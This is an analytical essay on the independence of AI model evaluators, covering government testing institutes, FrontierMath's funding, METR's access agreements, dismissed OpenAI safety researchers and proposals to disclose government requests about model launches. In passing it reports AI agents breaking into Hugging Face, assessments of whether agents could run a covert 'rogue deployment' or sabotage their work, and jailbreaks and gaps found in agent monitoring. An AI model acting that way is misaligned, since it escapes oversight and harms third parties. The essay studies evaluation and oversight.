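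The security concern is still real. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated break-in in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies more to small, poorly protected businesses than to a well-guarded bank. NIST later estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind American systems, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

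### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also used to have "safety" in its name, does much the same work with far more money.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $10 million a year, plus the loan | Roughly six to eight times as much |
| Staff | Small | More than three times as many |
| Reporting line | NIST, in the Commerce Department, and informally a White House office | The government's main office for frontier AI, with close ties to the prime minister's |
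| Recent publications | Assessments of Chinese models, and guidance | Results for American and Chinese models |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The two estimates of funding appear to differ because they use different figures for the centre's budget. The Associated Press compares the British budget with the centre's basic $10 million, while Transformer compares it with $15 million, which includes the loan. Both put the British budget at $80 million to $90 million a year.

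Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately, but outsiders cannot give it credit for them.

The British institute isn't independent of its government either. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. Close ties to political leaders therefore don't have to stop a testing office from publishing. Britain may find openness easier because most of the models its institute tests come from American companies. A better test of the institute's independence would be whether it published a damaging finding about Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

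### Measuring, deciding and promoting

A government that measures the risks of AI models may also want to decide on their release and promote its own industry. No single federal office formally does all three, but the Commerce Department contains both the testers and the export-control officials, and has a mission to help American business. The White House offices that now direct the testers also negotiate with developers about launches.

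Deciding on releases can distort the measurements. The centre depends on developers to share their models voluntarily, and a company that expects a bad score to lead to a ban will share less. Officials who have already made a decision may also not want contrary evidence published. If CAISI did think highly of Fable 5's safeguards, as Anthropic says, publishing its results would have embarrassed its own secretary.

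A department that wants foreign buyers to choose American models has little reason to publish their flaws, and it has a reason to approve a risky launch because delays are expensive. Some experts told Geo News that the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had increased global demand for GLM-5.2. Stopping a dangerous model may be worth the lost sales, but the official who has to answer for them is not the best person to judge.

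Measurement can also mislead the officials who decide on release. Hacking is fairly easy to score because an attack on a test network either works or fails. Manipulation and loss of control are much harder to score, so a release rule built around the available tests may neglect them, as the June executive order does.

One agency can both test products and set rules for them without losing the public's trust. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards that apply equally to imported and domestic cars. It has no mandate to make American cars dominate the world market. The AI centre already chooses its tests before it sees the results. It could follow the highway agency's example by running the same tests on American and Chinese models and publishing both sets of results on a fixed schedule, withholding only details that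 would help an attacker.

Congress has considered giving the centre a firmer position. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but officials could still withhold its reports unless the law required publication. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments. A move to Defense would separate the centre from trade promotion but place it in a department that has banned one of the companies whose models it tests.

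## Outside evaluators: who pays, who grants access, who may publish

Nonprofits, universities and private companies also test frontier models. Officials can't simply order these evaluators to stop publishing, but the evaluators usually need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and developers attach conditions to that permission.

### Six things to check

It is hard to judge all at once whether an evaluation is independent, but a reader can ask about six narrower things.

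| Part of independence | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Funding | Who pays the evaluator, and could they stop? |
| Choice of evaluator | Who picked this evaluator, and who could replace it? |
| Access | Which versions of the model did it see, with what information and for how long? |
| Method | Who chose the tests and the pass mark? |
| Publication | Who can delay, cut or block the report? |
| Outside ties | Do governments, campaign groups or rival developers fund or employ the evaluator? |

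An evaluator can have independent funding, good access to a model or freedom to publish without having all three. A university team with its own grant may see only the public version of a model. A consultancy that the developer hires may see the training data but need approval for everything it publishes. The owners of Chatbot Arena let the public decide the scores, but they also sell evaluations to the developers they rank.

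Readers probably overlook access most often. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. A tester's failure to get round a model's safeguards in three days is much weaker evidence of safety than the same failure after three months with full documentation.

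### What a veto does to the numbers

Suppose an evaluator runs a safety test on 20 models and five fail, a failure rate of 25%. The developers have a right to veto publication and use it to withhold three of the failures. The evaluator publishes the other 17 results, which are all correct but include only two failures, so the failure rate appears to be about 12%.

Readers can correct for withheld results only if they know how many tests took place. If an evaluator publishes 17 results, two of them failures, and may also disclose that it tested 20 models and withheld three results, readers can work out that the true failure rate lies between 10% (if all three passed) and 25% (if all three failed). The higher figure is the better guess because companies rarely suppress good news. Publishing the number of tests takes almost no effort and reveals no trade secrets.

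A veto can also affect reports that nobody blocks, because an evaluator who expects the developer to object to a harsh conclusion may write a milder one and leave no record of the change.

### FrontierMath: a sponsor that could see the answers

Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. At the same time, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

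Epoch AI gave a fuller account of its arrangement with OpenAI in January 2025, after a critic raised the matter on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had commissioned 300 math problems, owned them and could see most of the questions and solutions. It had promised not to train its models on them, but only verbally. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, so many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, called the lack of openness a mistake and said the group should have negotiated harder.

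The main problem was that OpenAI, which funded the test, was also competing on it, could see the answers and had a contract that kept this quiet. The funding itself was less of a problem, since somebody has to pay experts to write hard questions. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but OpenAI ran the December 2024 test itself, so nobody outside could check its 25% score. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had released a different version of the model, and the two tests used different amounts of computing power and different sets of problems.

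Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It also prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model trained on the other solutions would probably score noticeably worse on these 50. These changes fixed the disclosure problem and part of the access problem, but OpenAI still owned the questions it had paid for.

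### METR's rules on money and drafts

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents. It accepts no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from developers' employees who were not senior decision-makers, provided such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

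Evaluators that don't take developers' money need other funders. METR's supporters include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says that humanity could lose control of AI, and some donors presumably give because they agree. Readers who doubt that danger can reasonably keep this in mind when reading its reports. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times what Congress gives the government's testing centre in a year. An evaluator can therefore operate without developers' money, but it still needs them to grant access.

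METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* relied on access granted by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR examine their best internal models and gave it private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

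Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its reports for the company's approval. For this report, the companies could decide what non-public information about them appeared, but could not veto publication. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor corrections and additions in response.

However, any company could have left the pilot silently before it approved its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. This is the same problem as the missing results in the invented example. METR also mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected such judgements. That admission is unusually honest, and it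 gives readers a reason to suspect that the report is too gentle on the companies.

METR does criticise the companies it depends on. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In another review, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and publicly assessed whether the redactions were justified. Such reviews let a developer withhold information from the public while an outsider checks whether it needs to be withheld.

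A developer can also affect a report without formal power over it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps. The researchers then changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators in after an accident. Their account is strong evidence that OpenAI influenced the tone, but there is no sign that it changed the findings.

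### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, about a month after that report appeared, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, gives both sides. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said wrong and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for looking at an executive's email, which she could still open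 because the IT department had never removed the access she once needed for work.

Korbak said in posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that talking to METR had been his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

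Neither side disputes that contact with METR played a part in the firings, so the evidence for that is strong. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule. OpenAI can't let each employee decide which secrets to share, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss individuals, but it has not publicly described any particular document or message that the researchers mishandled. The evidence that OpenAI was punishing criticism is weak, because it rests mainly on timing and the word of the people it fired. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, documents that all three had recently expressed alarm in public. Many colleagues who had also done so kept their jobs.

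The dismissals could make evaluations worse even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. METR noticed gaps in the transcripts, but an evaluator often learns that something is missing only because an employee mentions it. Employees who don't know what they may say will probably say less. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. The company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, but that doesn't commit it to anything specific until it publishes the rules.

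Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but it has not done so. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. In November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR.

### Employee-level access at Anthropic

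An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices, often for months, instead of testing a nearly finished model from outside. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

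Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out Apollo's terms.

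| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Chemical and biological weapons | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Limited | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Needs approval to publish | No | Yes | No, except for some information from employees |
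| What the developer can cut | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Anything, by refusing approval | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |
| Can object to cuts publicly | Yes | Not announced | Yes, by explaining how they affect the conclusions |

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that in an essay on 30 November Amodei said METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had "employee-like access". In October, only METR had it. SecureBio was on the lowest level, and the work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was at an early stage. Anthropic had said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights once the group had reviewed part of the August risk report, and it may have done so by 30 November. Unless Anthropic publishes new terms for the other two, the safer assumption is that the phrase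 fully applies only to METR.

The new access is an improvement for METR, which in earlier reviews relied largely on existing documents that Anthropic shared and on the company's answers to its questions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic now encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. An evaluator who can talk to engineers and look at internal tools is much more likely to find undocumented problems.

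Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and decides how much access each one gets. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner or ask one to leave. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access involves a tradeoff, even if nobody says so.

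Accenture's position is the hardest to defend. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty may do excellent technical work, but Accenture, its parent company, would have a lot to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic.

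The developers have good reasons for some of these limits. An evaluator may examine a rival's model next, and details of how a company trains its models could be very valuable to that rival. Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The companies discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Observers would make employees less frank, and the ban would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company. METR uses a better solution at Anthropic, where even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work.

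An unusual restriction in its terms at OpenAI lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This may protect readers from an employee's careless, mistaken remark. It also lets OpenAI delay or weaken a finding by declining to confirm it, although Apollo may then disclose the refusal. thezvi welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

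### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Several proposals would make evaluators less dependent on the developers' goodwill. Each protects different parts of independence.

| Proposal | What it mainly protects | Main cost | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded audits | Access and method | Expert staff and secure facilities | Mostly the developers |
| Minimum standards for evaluations | Publication and access | Little money, but developers give up some control | Developers and evaluators |
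| Licensed verifiers | Method, and partly the choice of evaluator | A licensing office and the verifiers' fees | Taxpayers for the office, developers for the fees |
| A central fund that assigns evaluators | Funding and choice of evaluator | A compulsory charge and a body to run it | Developers jointly |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Choice of evaluator and access to public models | Developers find it harder to tell researchers from attackers | Universities and foundations |

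Miles Brundage and colleagues made the most detailed case for audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They want outside auditors to check developers' safety and security claims using deep access to private information. They define four levels of assurance, from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to catch even a developer that tries to deceive its auditors. Readers can use the level to judge roughly how much to trust a clean result. But a thorough audit is expensive, and a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Critics quoted by Tom's Hardware compare this to conflicts of interest in accounting and think only government regulation will be enough.

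Minimum standards would be the easiest to introduce. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. In October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that developers disclose redactions and limits on access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests publishing summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators and trusted third parties. This answers much of the objection about trade secrets, but a voluntary standard has little effect on a developer that refuses to adopt it.

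Under a system of licensed verifiers, a government licenses private organisations to certify developers and can withdraw a careless verifier's licence. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a version of this system that would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The government wouldn't have to hire all the experts itself. However, developers would still choose their verifiers, giving verifiers a commercial reason to be lenient.

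An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that conflicts of interest among auditors are a serious problem and that governments can reduce them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports that factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and that these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, and pollution is easier to measure than a model's ability to deceive. Even so, it is a strong argument for having someone other than the company under examination choose and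 pay the evaluators.

Frontier developers could easily afford such a fund. If the six companies that signed the White House safety accord split $71 million a year, the sum METR recently raised, each would pay about $12 million. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to a political group in 2026. Choosing who runs the fund is harder, because a government that assigns the evaluators could favour those whose findings it likes.

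Bommasani and colleagues recommended a safe harbour, a legal protection for researchers who examine a model in good faith. This would let them test public models without fear that the developer will sue them, and nobody would have to pick an official evaluator. The protection wouldn't help with unreleased models, which researchers would still need an invitation to test.

### Keeping pressure out of a result

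One step evaluators can take to protect their results without a new law is to announce their thresholds before they run a test. Suppose an evaluator announces that it will call a model high-risk if it completes more than 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 63%. A developer that wants a better verdict, or an official who wants a worse one, must then argue openly for a different threshold. If the evaluator hadn't set a threshold beforehand, someone could privately press it to choose 65% after seeing the result. An evaluator can still change a threshold that turns out to be wrong, as long as it gives its reasons and also publishes the result under the old one.

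It also helps if the evaluator doesn't decide whether a model is released. METR can publish an alarming result about Claude but can't stop Anthropic from launching it, so it has less reason to fear being blamed for lost sales. Amodei has suggested that Congress could let the government's testing centre decide when developers must pause training. That might well make dangerous training runs less likely, but the centre would then both measure the risk and make the most controversial decision about it. Congress could avoid this by having one body run the tests and another order the pause.

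METR and Redwood disclosed that they had adjusted their tone after comments from OpenAI, but readers would learn more from a written list of each outside request for changes, who made it and what the researchers did about it. The list should include requests from donors, officials and campaign groups. Many requests will be proper, since developers know their own systems and often correct mistakes. One weakness is that people who want to apply improper pressure will try to keep it off the list.

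Finally, a second evaluator with a different sponsor can repeat the most important tests. If a government-funded team and one funded by private donors agree, that is fairly good evidence that neither sponsor determined the answer. The second team needs its own access, however. Two teams working from the incomplete transcripts that OpenAI first supplied after the Hugging Face break-in could have agreed and both been wrong. OpenAI's four embedded evaluators don't automatically provide this check, because each is concentrating on a different question.

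## Disclosing outside influence on a model

Apollo can tell the public how OpenAI's cuts affect its conclusions, but nobody has to tell the public when an official asks OpenAI to delay a model or when a lobby group asks for a different answer. Although developers, lobbyists and researchers already disclose many related things, such a request can fall outside almost every existing disclosure rule.

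### What the current rules would reveal

| Where to look | What it contains | A request to delay a release | A request to change an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lobbying reports | Clients, spending, subjects and the agencies contacted | Not if an official made it | Not if an official made it |
| EU lobbying register | Lobbyists' budgets and the laws that interest them | Not if an official made it | Not if an official made it |
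| Reports under California's SB 53 | Release date, intended uses and summaries of catastrophic risks | Not required | Not required |
| Reports under the EU code of practice | How the developer decided to go ahead, including outside input | Probably, but only to the regulator | Only if it concerns a systemic risk |
| System cards | Tests, risks and safeguards | If the developer chooses | If the developer chooses |
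| Company reports on government requests | Demands for users' data, and sometimes for the removal of content | No | Rarely |
| Conflict-of-interest statements in journals | Authors' funders, employers and investments | No | No |

The lobbying registers cover attempts to influence governments, so they don't record the most forceful requests in the American cases, which came from governments. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, lobbyists report every quarter which agencies they contacted and about what. The act exempts public officials doing their jobs, so nobody files a report when the White House calls Sam Altman. A campaign group that writes to OpenAI doesn't have to report the letter either, because OpenAI isn't a public body. The EU register also leaves out public authorities. Since 2025 the European Commission has published minutes of its managers' meetings with lobbyists, which might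 mention a model's launch if they met to discuss it.

SB 53 requires developers to issue a report with each new frontier model. They must give the release date but needn't explain why they chose it. The largest developers must also describe how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, so an outside request might be indirectly apparent from the report if officials tested the model before release. Charnock and colleagues note that California also receives quarterly summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but that the law doesn't specify what these summaries should include. Their proposal for such reports has fifteen example questions, none about outside requests.

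The EU code comes closest to what is needed. Companies that sign its safety chapter must describe whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, affects their decisions to go ahead with a model. They must also explain in a report on each model how they made that decision. OpenAI has signed the code, so it should have told the Commission's AI Office about the American request to limit GPT-5.6. These reports are confidential, and developers publish only a summary, and only where doing so helps to deal with systemic risks. Officials in Brussels may therefore know more about the White House's request than most members of Congress. The code would usually not cover a demand that a chatbot describe a politician more favourably.

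OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish counts of government demands for users' data. These reports don't cover requests about AI systems, but they would be a good template for disclosing them. Many journals ask authors about money and employment, and medical journals also ask whether a funder could restrict publication, but no editor asks AI companies such questions about a system card.

US purchasing policy has an odder gap, because agencies may ask vendors about changes made for any government except the US federal one.

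### A request that disappeared from a system card

OpenAI disclosed the government's request in the introduction to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, and promised an updated card for the full launch. The updated *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, omits the disclosure. It also doesn't mention CAISI's tests, though it describes those of the UK's AI Security Institute in detail. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and expected to find more.

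Researchers will consult the final card for years, and nothing in it indicates that a government had delayed the launch. OpenAI may have deleted the paragraph about the preview only because the preview was over. But the company has since added a dated note to the card about a new testing method, and it could have kept a dated note about the request too.

More importantly, the card also doesn't mention any changes made in response to government testing. Altman told CNBC on 9 July that government testers had found problems, and that OpenAI had fixed some and defended other behaviour as desirable. Asked whether OpenAI had made changes and added safeguards as a result, he answered "Yes, of course" and spoke of "many changes". Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, notes that he gave no details. Without this interview, the request would seem to have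 affected only the date and the customers.

One clue from comparing the two cards is a paragraph OpenAI added in July, where it says that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the strongest version, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, at some inconvenience to harmless users. OpenAI doesn't credit officials there. The stricter safeguards could have come from CAISI's tests, the British tests, the work of four private firms that had been testing since 3 June, or OpenAI's own plans.

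The evidence that US officials influenced GPT-5.6's safeguards is moderate. Altman had a reason to flatter officials who could delay his next launch, but admitting that a finished product needed many changes is slightly awkward for its maker. Nobody outside the talks can tell which safeguards the officials affected.

### What a useful record would contain

A developer could solve much of this problem by publishing a short model record alongside the system card. Most of the record's parts can come from existing proposals. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies keep a register of important decisions. Each entry would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the whole entry, and the public would get a summary.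 Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which they declare as an interest.

They designed the register for a company's own decisions, so it needs more detail about outsiders who try to change them. FIRE's proposed disclosure law for federal officials covers part of this. Combining these ideas gives a record with seven entries:

- Who asked: the organisation or government office, and the senior person responsible.
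- Under what authority: the statute or contract clause, or the word "none".
- On what evidence: the test result, incident or argument behind the request, and who checked it.
- What they requested, in their own words where possible, including any mention of consequences.
- What changed: the developer's plan before the request and its decision afterwards, even if they are the same.
- When it ends: a date or condition after which the restriction lapses unless someone renews it.
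- Who can review it: a court, an inspector, a committee or nobody.

The entry on what changed is the most useful for judging influence, and the developer should write it before acting on the request. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if a company logs an objection only afterwards, the record shows that someone heard it, but not that it could have made a difference. The expiry date comes from their rule for AI agents, which would stop on a set day unless a named owner renewed them.

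Developers should also record the requests they refuse. Otherwise readers will see only the cases where pressure worked and can't tell whether companies that refuse get into trouble. The list should include requests to postpone a launch, exclude customers, alter a safeguard or change how a model discusses a subject. Routine messages, such as a tester's bug report, don't need an entry.

### The GPT-5.6 preview as an example

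| Entry | What happened | How the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The US government | Disclosed by the company |
| | The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy | Known only from reporting |
| | Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross took part in the talks | Disclosed by the company |
| Authority | None, since tests and meetings were voluntary | Disclosed by officials |
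| Evidence | Hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Mythos | Known only from reporting |
| | The results of the government's own tests | Unknown |
| Request | Start with a small group of partners | Disclosed by the company |
| | Let officials approve each partner | Known only from reporting |
| What changed | A limited preview replaced the planned open launch | Disclosed by the company |
| | OpenAI added safeguards after government tests | Disclosed by the company |
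| | Which safeguards it added | Unknown |
| When it ends | In the "coming weeks", and in fact on 9 July | Disclosed by the company |
| | What OpenAI had to do first | Unknown |
| Who can review it | No body named | Unknown |

OpenAI disclosed six of the fourteen items, more than most companies would have volunteered. But a reader has to collect them from an announcement, a superseded system card and interviews. For example, Quartz (2026) reports that Altman named the three senior officials when he spoke to CNBC.

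Officials disclosed only one item, which an unnamed White House spokesperson mentioned while denying that OpenAI had needed permission. *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners* reports that in June an official had told CNN only that the administration was working with developers on shared approaches.

The approval of partners shows why the exact wording matters. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. In a leaked memo, Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". He then posted on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*). The post strongly suggests that the memo was accurate but does not confirm it. The White House official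 quoted by Axios in July gave the opposite impression. If both sides had been required to complete this entry in June, they would have had to agree on a description or openly contradict each other.

OpenAI has never published the partners' names, possibly for good commercial reasons. Without the names, outsiders can't check whether officials favoured certain companies or rejected any.

### Protecting secrets

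Some requests would be dangerous to publish in full. If the NSA asks for a delay because a model can attack a particular type of power-station controller, naming the controller would help attackers. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let the government classify the contents of a record but never its existence, and would require a stated reason and period for anything withheld. That rule would have worked well for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI was advertising the model's hacking ability. It would have worked badly for the NSA's request to pause cryptography research, because foreign intelligence services could have inferred from the request alone that the models had found something. In rare cases like this, the government has a good argument for temporarily hiding even the existence of a request, provided that someone outside the executive is told immediately.

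**Confidential filing** would make that possible. The president must already report covert operations in secret to Congress's intelligence committees, or in exceptional cases to only eight congressional leaders. A developer could likewise send its full record to a committee with members of both parties, or to a department's inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct there.

A complaint can go to Congress or an inspector general, but neither is ideal. Members of Congress who learn a secret can't share it with voters, and a president can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. Filing with both makes a complaint harder to suppress.

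Delayed disclosure is a better answer to commercial secrecy. Rivals could learn from a record published before launch that a model exists and roughly when to expect it, but that information loses most of its value once the model is on sale. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar short delay for some information about internal models. A law could require the model record within 90 days of launch, which for GPT-5.6 would have meant by 7 October. Because officials could otherwise renew the delay indefinitely, they would have to give someone else a new written reason for extending it.

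Developers already write separate internal and public versions of some documents. For example, OpenAI's public account of GPT-5.6's safeguards summarises an internal report that also contains details useful to attackers. Charnock and colleagues concede that even a careful summary can't remove every risk to a company's reputation. However, reputational risk is a poor reason to hide a government's role in a product.

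**Counts without details** reveal the least. Since 2015, US law has let companies report how many secret national-security demands for data they receive, in broad ranges such as 0 to 499. A developer might similarly report that it received 12 requests about its models in a year, agreed to five, partly agreed to three and refused four. Such counts would show whether companies ever refuse.

The ranges used to report data demands would be useless here, since a developer launches only a few models a year and probably receives few such requests. Exact numbers would reveal which model was involved if a company reported one request in a quarter when it launched one model. A yearly total for the whole industry would hide this better, but nobody could use it to judge a single company. Any count would also give the same weight to a small filter change and a two-week delay of a flagship model.

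### Retaliation, candid advice and too much information

A developer that names an official in a disclosure may face retaliation at its next launch. The insurers in *Vullo* had a similar reason not to sue. Mandatory disclosure would give the developer some protection, since it could tell an angry official that it had no choice. Requiring officials to disclose their requests too would help more, because an inspector could compare the two lists and ask about any request that appeared on only one.

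This protection would be incomplete, because an official can always find another excuse to punish a company. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that publishing who holds power inside a developer also shows outsiders where to apply pressure, so they would keep the names of employees who objected out of the public summary. It would make sense to leave out the names of junior officials and testers too.

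The objection that disclosure discourages candid advice is harder to answer. Developers need to hear bad news early, and an official who expects every conversation to be published may stop calling. Others may recommend caution every time, because few people get blamed for a delay that proves unnecessary. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that their own proposal carries this danger, because people who are too exposed choose whatever is easiest to defend.

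The British institute's experience suggests that the risk is manageable, at least for technical advice. OpenAI published the institute's embarrassing findings and promised to continue working with it. Developers can also keep a flaw confidential until they have fixed it. The record mainly needs to show when officials go from reporting a flaw to asking a company not to launch. Some officials will make that request in person and hope that nobody writes it down, but a legal duty would at least give the company's staff a reason to record it.

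Adding a hundred pages of correspondence to a model's system card would also make it harder to find the few requests that mattered. The final GPT-5.6 card already has 47 figures. Seven short entries at the front, in the same format for every developer, would take a few minutes to read. Developers should have to write "no requests" when there were none, so that readers notice if an entry is missing.

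### Why disclosure isn't enough

If an official threatened to investigate a developer unless its chatbot praised the president, the threat would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, even if both sides published a complete and accurate record the next day. In *Vullo*, part of the alleged campaign against the NRA took place in open letters. A record makes such a threat easier to challenge in court, but it doesn't make up for the official's lack of legal authority or evidence. A request can also be justified even if it has to stay secret for a while, as the NSA's concern about encryption may have been.

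Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, having to explain a decision, from accountability, which also means that the explanation can have consequences. A published record provides only answerability. If no one can overturn a bad request or discipline the person who made it, officials may come to treat the record as paperwork. The lack of a known reviewer for the GPT-5.6 preview matters for this reason.

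Disclosing outside influence on an evaluation does not remove it either. Even if Epoch AI had announced OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath from the beginning, OpenAI would still have seen most of the answers. Similarly, if the government's testing centre printed "approved by the White House" on every report, readers would know about the White House's control, but the White House would still have it.

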